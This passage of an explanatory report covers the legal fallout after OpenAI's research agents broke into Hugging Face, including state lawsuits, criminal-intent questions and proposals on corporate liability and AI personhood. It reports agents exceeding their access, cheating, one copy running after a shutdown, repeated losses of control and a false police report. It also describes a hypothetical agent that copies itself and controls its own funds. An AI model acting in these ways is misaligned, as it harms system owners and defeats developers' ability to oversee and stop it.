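| 20–29 July | OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement, shut down the research models three days later, and found a last copy running on 29 July |

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) because, they argue, these words make a series of management decisions look like a machine acting on its own. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk building the company's defence for it. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, calls a related problem "accountability laundering". Fortune (2026) describes it as a shell game in which the designer, deployer, business customer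 and user can each blame another. Calling the agents rogue would create a moral crumple zone in reverse, because the machine would be blamed for what the people in charge did.

The timeline supports much of this criticism. OpenAI could have stopped the tests, and it had evidence that agents were exceeding their limits. It therefore had considerable control and foresight, even if nobody could have guessed that the agents would choose Hugging Face. Alerts look clearer in hindsight, and outsiders don't know how many false alarms the staff had dealt with that month. These excuses are more plausible for May than for July, by which time agents had compromised an internal system.

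"Misaligned" can still be an accurate description. Engineers need to know why the agents cheated, and a company can be careless in how it tests a misaligned model. The description is misleading only if people stop investigating once they have applied it.

### The lawsuits over the break-in

Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. But if victims commonly settle this way, the public may never see the evidence, and somebody else has to bring a case.

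On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the break-in was serious.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit, LASST, relies on California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. The ban removes one defence, but it does not prove LASST's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It also concerns harm to the plaintiff, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't help LASST, whose own computers nobody entered.

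On 12 November four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the break-in alongside incidents involving other companies' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Public authorities had started investigating in the summer. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand from 15 states. The states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws. OpenAI said it was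 reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish the findings. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, California, Montana and Florida had also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company deceived the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). California argues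 that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to its published technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards. The reply may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it also suggests the problem was well known, which makes it harder to call the break-in unforeseeable.

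California is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each loss of control, a defendant would owe $200,000 for eighty of them, a negligible sum for OpenAI. In some false advertising cases, California courts have instead counted each person misled. If the court did that here and found that OpenAI had misled a million people about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

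### Proving intent under computer-crime law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that the reports on the incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to the case. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after the break-in was over.

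Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Department of Justice cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current law to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could do this. That is a strong argument for blaming later companies. In criminal law, though, a company that knows agents sometimes break into computers may not count as knowing that its agents are breaking into a particular one. Its conduct looks more like recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.

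Asking the agents what they intended might not help. A commenter on the forum post *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?* doubts that a model has access to the truth about its past intentions. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Someone who operates an agent would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and had failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy says executives might go to prison.

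Almost any developer of an advanced model now knows that the model can hack, so a prosecution would depend mostly on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. "Should have known" is also an unusually low standard for a crime that could carry a prison sentence. Ohm would replace proof of intent with strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

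### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a crime that only companies could commit. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The company had developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would have to produce the evidence about its safeguards, which it already has, and nobody would need to show what the AI or any employee intended. British law already has a similar offence for large organisations that fail to prevent fraud by people acting for them.

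Mihailis Diamantis has instead suggested that criminal law treat an AI that a company controls like an employee. American companies can already be guilty of crimes that employees commit in their work and for the company's benefit. Slabe objects that the proposal ignores how careful the company was. A critic quoted in *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* similarly argues that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the victim's stitches, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose.

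Unlike damages, a conviction publicly condemns the company and allows a judge to put it on probation and supervise its reforms. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

The proposal's weak point is its threshold for harm. Slabe accepts that the damage at Hugging Face was contained, so a law that required grave harm might not cover the incident that prompted the proposal. A low threshold would cover the referral system every year, and its developer would have to keep proving that its precautions were reasonable. It would also be hard to decide what is reasonable while laboratories are still working out how to contain their own agents.

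### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Most of the public lawsuits against OpenAI concern what it told customers. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions, and conversations that assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

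OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and its suit also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

Consumer protection law lets the states avoid most of the difficulty about intent, because a court can compare the company's promises with what its staff knew without deciding what a chatbot intended. This works only if the company made promises. A developer that openly admitted its product was dangerous would be harder to sue for deception, even if the product did the same harm.

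The GUARD Act, a bill that a Senate committee passed unanimously in April, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

### Legal personhood for AI

If no human deserves punishment, a legislature could make the AI itself a defendant. Companies are already legal persons without being human. An AI with that status could own money, buy insurance and pay damages, so a victim would not have to work out which of several firms was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI did not need legal personality.

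In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examine cases where an AI causes serious harm and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. They argue that punishing the AI would be coherent, since the law already punishes companies, and that it might deter developers and express condemnation. They still reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability.

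Personhood could also protect the companies that profit from AI. Suppose the referral system became a legal person with $1 million. If the 100 patients it missed had each lost $50,000 and could sue only the system, each would receive $10,000, while the developer kept its profits. A legislature could require the system to hold more money or carry insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the developer without creating a new legal person.

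Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws don't change the liability of developers and deployers, but they make it harder for a company to argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot is a separate legal entity.

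California knew whom to sue in the OpenAI hacking case because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), who founded the AI Rights Institute, describes a harder, hypothetical case in which an agent has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own digital money, so nobody can trace its owner. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez says no current technology would prevent one.

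Legal personhood would add little even where only the AI agent holds the key to its money. American courts already let the government bring a case against property itself, such as a ship or a bundle of cash, without treating it as a person. The practical difficulty would be seizing the money, since a judgment against the agent would not produce the key. Whoever first launched the agent could still be liable if investigators found them.
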